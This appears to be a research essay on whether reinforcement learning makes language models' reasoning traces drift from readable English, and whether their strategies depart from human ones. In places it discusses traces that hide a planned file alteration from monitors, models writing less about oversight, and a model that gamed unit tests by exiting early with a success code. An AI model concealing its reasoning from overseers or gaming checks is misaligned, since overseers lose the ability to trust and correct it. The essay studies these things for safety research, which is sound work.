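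A trace can be easy to read and still be of little use to a monitor. For example, a model might write "I'll check both files and then submit the report" without mentioning that it also plans to alter one of the files. A word-frequency test would find nothing unusual in that sentence, and a legibility grader would give it full marks. A trace that openly stated the plan in broken English would get a poor legibility score but still alert the monitor.

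Training can also make a model write less about a subject without changing its style. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, an o3 checkpoint from late in its capabilities training discussed oversight or grading in 54.9 per cent of samples, compared with 2.7 per cent for the released model. Misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or not to write down its reasoning about oversight. At the time, OpenAI was still looking for a way to tell which had happened.

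A change in a model's architecture could also reduce how much of its reasoning it writes down. None of the four measures of odd language would detect this, because the remaining text could still be ordinary English. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told the magazine they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, and not because the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models did their reasoning without writing it down.

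## Explaining odd language in reasoning traces

A model may write strangely because nothing in its training rewards readable wording, because the strange wording helps it reason, or because a server is running it incorrectly. These causes have different implications for drift. Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits unlimited language drift, and they found RLVR traces harder to follow than SFT traces in two of three small models. This is good evidence that RLVR can make traces less readable, but it does not show that RLVR must do so or that strange traces contain better reasoning.

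### Faults in running the model

Before looking for a cause in training, researchers should check that the model is running properly. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model that many companies host, and a badly configured copy can start producing unrelated words. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) repeated Jose's legibility test of R1 with a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent of Jose's traces had scored above 7. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 per cent, so the more readable copy was probably the one running correctly.

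Jose replied that the evidence was convincing and that bad hosting had contaminated the original results. This removes much of the evidence that R1 writes illegibly. Bad hosting probably also explains much of the conflict with Emmons and colleagues, who gave R1's traces near-perfect scores. Jose thinks the results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but isn't confident about that. Hosting faults can't explain o3's odd vocabulary, because OpenAI's researchers found it in their own checkpoints.

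### Causes in training

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the first six causes in the table. The last two, length penalties and training on the trace itself, came up in later discussion.

| Possible cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering | Reward doesn't depend on wording, so wording changes at random | Rewarding ordinary language costs no accuracy |
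| A better language | Odd words express more, or take fewer tokens | Removing them costs a lot of accuracy |
| Leftovers | Useless words happened to appear in rewarded answers | Removing them costs little or nothing |
| Clearing the context | Filler separates the model from a failed line of reasoning | Odd words come in large blocks, and less often when the model can use tools |
| Concealment | The model disguises its reasoning from overseers | Odd words are more common when the model expects monitoring |
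| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | Odd words appear mainly on unusual questions |
| Length penalties | Shorter traces earn more reward | Odd wording uses fewer tokens than plain wording |
| Training on the trace | Example traces or extra rewards shape the wording directly | Wording changes at the stage when developers apply this training |

The leftovers explanation follows from how GRPO assigns credit. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a useless phrase appears in 20 per cent of the correct answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, because it tends to follow a good step. In 100 answers, 10 correct ones make the phrase more likely and 5 wrong ones make it less likely, so it becomes more common although it never helped. A comment on 1a3orn's post quotes a similar observation from Meta's report on its CWM coding model, that gibberish usually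 lowers rewards and declines early in training but can increase later when some successful answers contain it.

The idea that models use odd language to hide their reasoning has less support. When answering science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do, according to 1a3orn, compared with 6,943 times as often in tests of its alignment. If the model were using the word to hide its intentions, it should have used it more in the alignment tests. This is only one word, though, and a model could conceal its reasoning in other ways.

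Random drift doesn't seem to fully explain the odd language either, because DeepSeek's small model scored slightly lower on coding when it was rewarded for consistent language. But any extra reward might lower scores by training the model on something other than correct answers. The causes can also combine. 1a3orn suggests that a useless phrase could survive by accident, later help the model abandon a failed approach, and eventually become part of its reasoning.

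### Attempts to produce odd language

In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), researchers tried to create models whose traces were hard to read but still useful. They used GRPO to train two small Qwen models, distilled from R1, on mathematics problems, varying the sampling temperature, the target length and the KL term.

When trained at a temperature of 1.5 with a small bonus for more random output, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote more and more stray words, while its accuracy on GSM8K stayed the same or rose. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus mostly prevented this. In longer training on a larger set of problems, the model learned to write some nonsense even without the bonus, and kept doing so when the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.

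The useful reasoning remained in plain language between the stray words. High-temperature sampling probably introduced those words, and the model learned to work around them. This fits the explanation that the words are leftovers much better than the idea that they form a superior private language.

The researchers also tried rewarding KL divergence from the starting model instead of penalising it. The models often solved the problem in ordinary prose and then added a long string of repeated characters. A large KL divergence can therefore come from meaningless text after the useful reasoning. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, traces often remained readable even with this reward.

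Length targets did not produce compressed reasoning. When the target was 50 tokens for every problem, the 7-billion-parameter model eventually stopped doing much useful calculation and adjusted its text to the right length. When the target fell gradually, its traces shrank to about 180 tokens and stayed generally readable, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

These results are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning readily produces a more efficient language, at least in small models. The starting models had already learned R1's style, and training changed only a small add-on to each network. Larger models trained for much longer might make better use of strange text.

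The same study proposes a better test of whether strange text is useful. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on the original traces and another on traces with the gibberish deleted. If both learned equally well, the gibberish probably contributed nothing. Deleting passages while a model is answering is a worse test because it forces the model to continue from text it would not normally have written.

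### Shorthand that saves no tokens

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty and a reward for staying in one language. As its traces get longer, the model starts to drop verbs and spaces and occasionally inserts Chinese words into English. This pattern could look like the start of a compressed private language, and LessWrong users debated it in 2026.

The token counts don't support that interpretation. In logic puzzles about animals, V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model was probably imitating hurried handwritten notes, where "Dg" does save effort. In one of its Chinese phrases, a character was replaced by another with the same pronunciation, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically.

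A length penalty may still have encouraged this style, because dropping verbs saves tokens. If so, the model moved towards a kind of human writing already in its training data, which is sharpening rather than a departure from imitation.

Critics replied that a model can become hard to monitor without inventing a language from scratch. Familiar words can gradually change meaning, as "watchers" did in OpenAI's o3. People's private notes can also be impossible for others to follow, even when every word is ordinary. Both sides can be right, because a trace can be human in style and still be of little use to an overseer.

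### Training applied to the trace

Developers sometimes shape reasoning traces directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching its o-series models to reason explicitly about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI also says it avoids direct optimisation pressure on traces during reinforcement learning, in a passage quoted by *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. These statements are compatible because a developer can use supervised fine-tuning on example traces without rewarding the model for what its traces contain.

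Safety training doesn't necessarily make reasoning traces more readable. One of the researchers who studied o3 wrote in a LessWrong debate that checkpoints from before its safety training lacked the most extreme repetition of words such as "disclaim". If safety training caused that repetition, researchers should not attribute it to RLVR. But the earlier checkpoints already used familiar words in unusual ways, so safety training can't explain all of o3's odd language.

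### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller define language drift mathematically as:

drift = average over prompts of KL(human distribution ‖ model)

This is a forward KL over the trace and the answer together. Sullivan and Koller assume that people, the models and the SFT data all give nonzero probability to every text up to a fixed length.

Their first theorem is that drift under RLVR has no upper limit. They treat RLVR as a series of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, where the reward depends only on the final answer. They then mix the starting model with a hypothetical model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Increasing the hypothetical model's share never lowers the expected reward, but it makes every other trace rarer. At a share of 99.9 per cent, the other traces are a thousand times rarer than at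 the start, which adds about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the drift. The share can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, so the drift can grow without limit.

The second theorem is that drift under SFT does have a finite limit. Each SFT checkpoint must fit the example data at least as well as the one before. A model that almost never produced some text in the data would fit badly, so SFT can't reduce the probability of any of that text to zero.

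But the limit in the proof can be very large. If a single text is a million times as probable among people as in the SFT data, the limit is at least about a million nats. Even a model that chose 5,000 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would drift by no more than 59,000 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that SFT keeps traces readable. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

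The third theorem is that, whatever limit a developer sets on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward. The best possible policy always gives the most probable correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, which this policy never gives, so its forward KL from the human distribution is infinite. Moving any less successful model slightly towards this policy raises its reward, so a model that already has the highest reward possible within the limit can improve only by exceeding it.

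### What the theorems leave open

Forward KL also increases when a model becomes less varied, even if its language stays ordinary. Suppose people solve a problem using 1,000 equally common wordings. One model uses a single one of these 99.9 per cent of the time and divides the remaining 0.1 per cent equally among the others. Another model writes gibberish 99.9 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally among all 1,000 human wordings. The first model's drift is 6.89 nats and the second's is 6.91, although the first uses only human wordings. The proof of the first theorem would also work if the imaginary model always wrote the same ordinary trace, so drift measured this way can be unlimited without any strange language.

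The third theorem is even less informative about readability. Suppose people solve a problem 90 per cent of the time, and a model reproduces their correct solutions in the same proportions but gives wrong ones only once in a million attempts. All its traces are human solutions, and its drift is only about 1.06 nats. Drift becomes infinite if the error rate reaches exactly zero, but no developer needs an error rate of exactly zero.

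Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a model can increase its reward by changing its answers but not its traces. They argue that this would still be language drift on problems that people usually get wrong, because the model would be attaching correct answers to incorrect reasoning, and the words in the trace would no longer mean what they used to.

The model could instead write the rare human traces that reach the right answer. If people succeed once in a million attempts and the model writes such traces 99 per cent of the time, its drift is about 4.6 nats, and its traces are as readable as the human ones. The model might explain even a previously unknown solution in plain English. The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's broader suggestion that developers can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested that trade-off experimentally.

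### Guessing answers from partial traces

To compare drift in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. They used DAPO for RLVR and human-written solutions for SFT, and ran five seeds for each method and model.

The researchers measured legibility by how well other models could guess the trained model's answer from part of its trace. For each question, the trained model wrote a trace and an answer. The researchers cut the trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90 per cent of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then tried to guess the answer from each partial trace without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

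The researchers subtracted the SFT score from the RLVR score at each point and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means the RLVR traces were harder to follow than the SFT traces. The table also includes results from a second test, in which the readers were models of the same type trained by the same method with different seeds.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
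| Base accuracy, counting first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other seeds as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Other seeds as readers, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

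After RLVR, reasoning traces from Llama and Gemma were harder to follow, but those from Qwen were not, because Qwen mostly learned to stop after its first answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour. When the base model can already nearly solve the task, reinforcement learning only has to sharpen the model's existing behaviour.

The differences may be small. The horizontal axis probably counts each step between cuts as one unit, which would make Llama's −0.24 an average gap of under 3 percentage points, although the gap could be wider near the end of the trace. If the axis were instead the fraction of the trace, Qwen's +0.56 would imply an average gap of 62 points, which seems too large because the average includes points where hardly anyone could guess the answer.

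The sample traces are also much milder than the strange passages from o3 or GPT-5. In one, Llama calls $100 "the total cost of the dog" when it is the price of grooming. In another, it writes "2 - 25 = 23". A reader who saw only "2 - 25 =" would probably guess −23, so the test can penalise bad arithmetic as well as odd language. It can also penalise a wordy trace whose last calculation comes late. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy reduces the arithmetic problem but does not remove the penalty for wordy traces.

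The choice of readers may also favour SFT. The readers are instruction-tuned models, which have probably seen many solutions in GSM8K's style, the style SFT teaches. Qwen may already have used that style before training, which would explain why its RLVR traces were equally easy to follow. With only three base models, the experiment can't separate this explanation from the one about new behaviour. The test would be more convincing with human readers or with solutions in several styles.

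The traces contributed to the models' answers. In nearly all runs, the probability of the final answer rose as the model received more of its own trace. Replacing the trace with one of similar length from another question lowered that probability. These results don't show that the odd wording contributed to the answers.

Sullivan and Koller interpret the results with other seeds as evidence that each RLVR run developed its own linguistic habits. But traces that are hard for the instruction-tuned readers may be hard for any reader. For Llama and Gemma, the differences were smaller when models from other seeds read the traces, which would be surprising if each run had a private language. Some of the same stray words also appeared in runs with different seeds in the high-temperature experiments. A useful control would be to have each model read its own partial traces. If it guessed its own answers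 much better than equally accurate models from other seeds did, the case for private habits would be stronger.

### What is possible and what is typical

The first theorem covers every sequence of checkpoints in which reward never falls, including sequences that no real algorithm would follow. GRPO, for example, can reinforce the strangest possible trace only if the model happens to write it. RL's Razor claims only that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to its starting point, so the theorem doesn't contradict it.

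Sullivan and Koller accept both ideas and expect the difficulty of the task to determine how much drift occurs. This is plausible because a model that rarely succeeds has to change more before it succeeds reliably, and has more opportunities to pick up odd phrases along the way. But a large change in problem-solving doesn't have to change the language much, since a model can describe an unfamiliar method in familiar words.

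A stronger experiment would train one base model on several sets of problems that it initially solves at different rates. Researchers could give each run the same number of updates and compare traces from checkpoints with similar final accuracy. If new behaviour causes language drift, legibility should fall most on the sets that were hardest at the start. If it falls equally on all sets, the amount of training is a better explanation.

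### What odd language is evidence of

Odd language that appears during reinforcement learning is evidence that training did not keep the model's wording from changing. It is only weak evidence that the model has learned to solve new problems, because the high-temperature runs produced gibberish on school mathematics that the starting model could already do. It also does not show that the model's solutions differ from people's, since a model can surround an ordinary calculation with meaningless words.

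Readable traces are just as hard to interpret. The Claude models in Jose's study wrote clearly, so strong performance doesn't require obviously strange language. But developers can train for clarity, as DeepSeek did with its language reward and Alibaba did by fine-tuning Qwen3 on clean traces. Participants in the LessWrong debate say Anthropic has acknowledged training some earlier Claude models' traces directly and using those models' traces to teach later ones. If so, Claude's readable style is weak evidence of what RLVR would have done without that training.

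This uncertainty can make it impossible to test the claim that RLVR naturally produces strange language, because its supporters can count any strange trace as evidence and attribute any readable one to undisclosed training. Developers could resolve much of the dispute by publishing legibility scores for checkpoints before and after each training stage, along with any rewards or example traces that affected the model's wording.

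## Judging whether a strategy is one no human would write

Whether a trained model has departed from imitation depends partly on what people do, so comparing it with its base model isn't enough to show that it has. Someone has to work out which strategy the model used and whether skilled people would use it too. Board games provide clear examples of successful moves that experts would have rejected. For language models, the most closely examined cases are mathematical proofs from 2026. Experts mostly recognised the tools in the arguments they could follow. None of these proofs comes with the comparisons needed to attribute it to reinforcement learning rather than scale, search or human guidance.

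### New wording, new solutions and new methods

The phrase "no human would write this" can refer to the wording, the solution or the method. Suppose a model adds the numbers from 1 to 100 and writes "fold ladder, fifty rungs of hundred-one". The wording is strange, but the method is the schoolbook trick of pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on. If the model uses the same trick to sum a series that nobody has summed before, it has found a new solution with a familiar method.

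A method is one that people would not try if capable people would pass over it even when given the problem and time to work on it. Showing this is much harder than showing that nobody has tried the method, because an open problem may have had only five serious attempts, all by specialists with the same training and the same hunch about the answer.

### A procedure for judging strategies

The same strategy can be worded in countless ways, so researchers should first describe it in a sentence or two that fits any wording, then count the solutions that match the description rather than the exact text. A description can be too broad, like "uses algebra", which matches almost every solution, or too detailed, like a full list of steps, which matches none. Researchers should therefore fix the level of detail before they look at the comparison solutions, and have two people write descriptions independently.

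The next step is to search for precedents in papers, forums and code, including those from neighbouring fields. A precedent shows that at least one person has used the method. Finding none is weaker evidence, because people rarely publish failed attempts or tricks they consider minor.

The researchers then estimate how often the base model and human solvers choose the strategy. Both should start with the same information, because someone told to look for a counterexample will try different things from someone told to find a proof. Research problems rarely attract the hundreds of qualified solvers needed to rule out even a 1 per cent rate, so experts usually have to estimate the human rate using their judgement.

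Experts should make this judgement without knowing who or what produced each solution. An editor can rewrite human and model solutions in one plain style, mix them, and ask experts whether they or their colleagues would have tried each method. The experts can also guess whether each solution came from a human or a model. With 20 of each, an expert who tossed a coin for every solution would get at least 26 right about 4 per cent of the time, so a score of 26 or more suggests that something still distinguishes the two groups. That difference may be only leftover style, so the editor should ask about method separately.

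To attribute a strategy to reinforcement learning, researchers also need to compare the models from before and after that training, giving both the same tools, hints and number of attempts.

### Calibrating the judgement on board games

Go is useful for calibration because AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contained a model of human play. Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself. At move 37 of the second game against Lee, it placed a stone on the fifth row near the edge, which commentators at first took for a mistake. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict human moves, gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, on a single decision.

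This would not be especially rare for a language model. A coverage test with 8,192 attempts would more likely than not find a strategy that the base model used at this rate. But if a survey gave 300 professionals the same position, there would be a 97 per cent chance that none of them played the move.

Low probability also means little unless the move is good. About 325 points on the board are free at move 37. If 200 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, human players would choose one of those 200 in 2 per cent of such positions. Most of these choices would be mistakes. Move 37 stands out because it helped win the game even though experts thought it was bad. Researchers should therefore look for rare strategies that succeed, and ask experts to judge them before revealing the result.

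The estimate of 1 in 10,000 also needs checking, because the network was trained on human games, which include few examples of such rare moves. Researchers could collect a million possible moves that the network gave about this probability. If its estimates are accurate, human players should have made about 100 of them.

Move 37 depended on search as well as reinforcement learning, since AlphaGo looked through possible continuations before each move. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, katbailey explains that the more often the search examined a move, the less it relied on the probability from the human-trained network and the more it relied on how well the resulting positions turned out, as judged partly by a network trained on self-play. Without the search, AlphaGo might have played a more conventional move.

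AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it didn't start by imitating human play. AlphaGo Zero learned Go the same way, and it rediscovered much of what human players knew as well as finding strategies of its own. So playing like a human doesn't prove that a system learned by imitation, because people and machines can find the same effective methods independently.

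In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving positions that illustrated them. Experts can learn a strategy they did not use before. So even if mathematicians fully understand a model's proof, this doesn't show that any of them would have tried it.

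### What text-novelty scores measure

Expert judgement is slow, so some researchers score a text's originality automatically. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text could be pieced together from snippets on the web. For each snippet length n, a program finds the share of the text's words that are not part of any snippet of at least n words with a match on the web. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of lengths. The program moves two pointers through the text, so it needs at most two lookups per word.

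The table shows invented scores for one solution written in two ways, using only three lengths.

| Shortest snippet counted | Words not covered, ordinary wording | Words not covered, odd wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 6 words | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 7 words | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Index | 2.00 | 2.70 |

The odd version scores higher although the solution is the same. Unusual numbers raise the score too, since a line of arithmetic with new figures will rarely match anything on the web. The index can also miss a new method, because a proof that nobody has thought of before may consist almost entirely of stock phrases such as "it follows from the previous lemma that".

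Liu and colleagues compared reasoning traces with an open pretraining corpus and reported that ProRL's traces had a higher Creativity Index than its starting model's, and that longer training raised the index further. They treat this as evidence of novel reasoning. The increase is good evidence that the text became less like the corpus, but language drift alone could cause that. ProRL's gains in coverage are more relevant to whether it found new solutions.

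A better version of the test would have one model rewrite both sets of traces in the same plain style before scoring them. If the gap then disappears, it probably came from the wording. Researchers should also score recent human solutions that are not in the corpus, because a text can score well just by being new.

### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, found by an internal model, of a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid, which gives many such pairs because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so many pairs of grid points are √65 apart, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. He believed no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs could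 grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) present a simplified proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, with comments from each of the nine mathematicians involved. An explicit version of their construction gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

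The model's method generalises Erdős's. His grid comes from one of the simplest number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. The model used an infinite sequence of number fields of increasing degree, a measure of their complexity, and kept the set of prime numbers fixed. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, considers the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. He writes that fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in parts of number theory, but letting the degree grow is much less common. The group also found earlier uses of such sequences in coding theory and sphere packing.

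At least one person, Jacob Tsimerman, had come close. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields of limited degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found the idea daunting because it often fails and takes a lot of time. Will Sawin explains that the easier route is discouraging because repeating Erdős's argument with any single number field gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help.

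Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a mathematician would have had to meet to find this approach: spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, believe in generalising the grid to other number fields, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. If each condition ruled out nine in ten of the remaining able mathematicians, one in 10,000 would meet all four. These rates are only illustrative, but they would make the approach about as rare as move 37.

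The human rate could be far higher under other conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the experts who commented on the proof had looked for a counterexample together, for as long as they spent studying the model's solution, they would have found one. In her view, the unusual part was deciding to look. Nobody can test this now on the same mathematicians, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always makes the steps seem more obvious than they were.

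Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts would find. If the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof in time t is k bits long, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hints could try every possible series. A 13-bit hint would be one of 8,192 possibilities, which is close to the 1-in-10,000 odds of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37.

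Gowers points out that a surprising hint should count for more, so "look for a counterexample" could be more than the one bit needed to choose between two options. If experts gave the conjecture a 2 per cent chance of being false, the hint would count as log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. Sawin supplied a further hint, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full series of hints is fairly short, and shorter than the one needed for the proof of a related conjecture by two human mathematicians, Guth and Katz. His measure is still informal, but researchers could try it by giving hints one at a time to experts who haven't seen a proof, and then to a base model.

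The experts in this case knew that a model had produced the proof. They were also commenting on a success that OpenAI chose to announce, and Wood notes that this success does not show how often models produce proofs that turn out to be wrong.

What reinforcement learning contributed is even harder to determine. Shankar observed that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample to the common belief. Rewarding results might encourage this persistence, but so might a prompt or enough computing time to pursue unpromising ideas. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objects that OpenAI offered no controls and reports that a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. But a disproof is easier to reproduce once people know that one exists. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is also a heavily trained model, so its success doesn't separate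 the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pretraining.

According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, human researchers adapted the method within a week to disprove another major conjecture. As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, experts could learn the strategy even though they had not used it on this problem before.

### Later proofs that are harder to judge

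OpenAI's proof of a Navier–Stokes result, released in September 2026, was much harder to assess. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians accepted the 166-page proof as correct mainly because OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

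An unreadable paper may still use a familiar method. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already close to a solution with the help of AI tools, so people at least had a promising approach. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew about their approach, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. If the methods were similar, this dispute would make it hard to tell whether the model had found its method independently.

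An expert who judges the written proof might be judging a different strategy from the one the computer checked. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Extensive search is a strong rival explanation here. NPR reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, producing some 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying the decisive idea, there was a 63 per cent chance that at least one would try it. The group's success is therefore weak evidence of what a single trained model tends to do.

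OpenAI's results on 372 open problems, released in October, took much less computing per problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports an average equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which rules out a similar swarm for most results. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so these successes are a selected 9 per cent of them. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the others, outsiders can't tell how many approaches the model tried before it found one that worked.

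The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. The model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues tentatively rate the originality of the ideas as low, because the proof's stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. kwnorton adds in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that earlier techniques by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to the work. On this evidence, the result was much more surprising than the method. OpenAI also says that it did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the three-hour average doesn't indicate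 how much search went into it.

In November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians checked the proof's 17 million lines of Lean with several programs. The proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether its ideas are new.

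Its general direction has a clear human source. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of Stepanov's proof does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge's letter, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the suggested length as √X for a sum of X terms. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but he also wrote, "And yet, what else could it be?" His expectation is evidence that people would not have tried this length, though his question gives a reason to doubt that.

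There is only one human alternative to compare. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reposts a news report, quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford as saying that Alessandro Masullo's incomplete proof, written without AI, takes a completely different approach. One person's different approach doesn't show that no human would have taken Alpöge's. Alpöge himself chose the starting point, and Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared him to a skilful jockey on a fast horse.

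The suggestion about the chain would make a good test case. Researchers at Anthropic could give Claude's base model the same conversation up to that point and sample its next suggestion several thousand times. If √X appeared regularly, the base model could already produce the idea once Alpöge had set up the problem. If it never appeared, they could repeat the test with checkpoints from successive stages of training to find out at which stage it became likely. They could also show the same conversation to number theorists who haven't read the letter and ask what they would suggest next.

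### Gaming a test

Models can also find surprising ways to earn a reward without doing the task. In 2025 OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned to do this while training on programming problems. The training system ran unit tests on the model's code and treated a certain exit code as success. The model learned to end the program with that exit code before all the tests had run, so its solution passed whether or not it worked.

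Any programmer would recognise the exit-code trick, because exit codes are a basic part of programming and students have long looked for ways to fool automatic graders. It therefore doesn't count as a departure from imitation, even if the starting model almost never used it. It also shows why "successful" needs a careful definition, since the trick passed the checker without doing what the developer wanted.

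The case for attributing the behaviour to reinforcement learning is stronger here than for the proofs, because the trick spread during training and the reward favoured it. But telling whether training introduced the trick or made an existing one common would require knowing how often the starting model used it. When researchers rewarded small models for diverging from the starting model, the models added a string of repeated characters to finished solutions. This is a clearer example, because nobody writes mathematics like that and the reward plainly encouraged it. Even so, people use the same strategy when they pad an essay to reach a word count.

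A cheat that no person had used would be stronger evidence of drift, but difficult to confirm. People who cheat have good reason not to publish their methods, so a search of the literature would miss many of them. Asking security specialists and exam designers would work better. Before revealing the model's exploit, researchers could show them the checker and ask them to list every way they would try to fool it.
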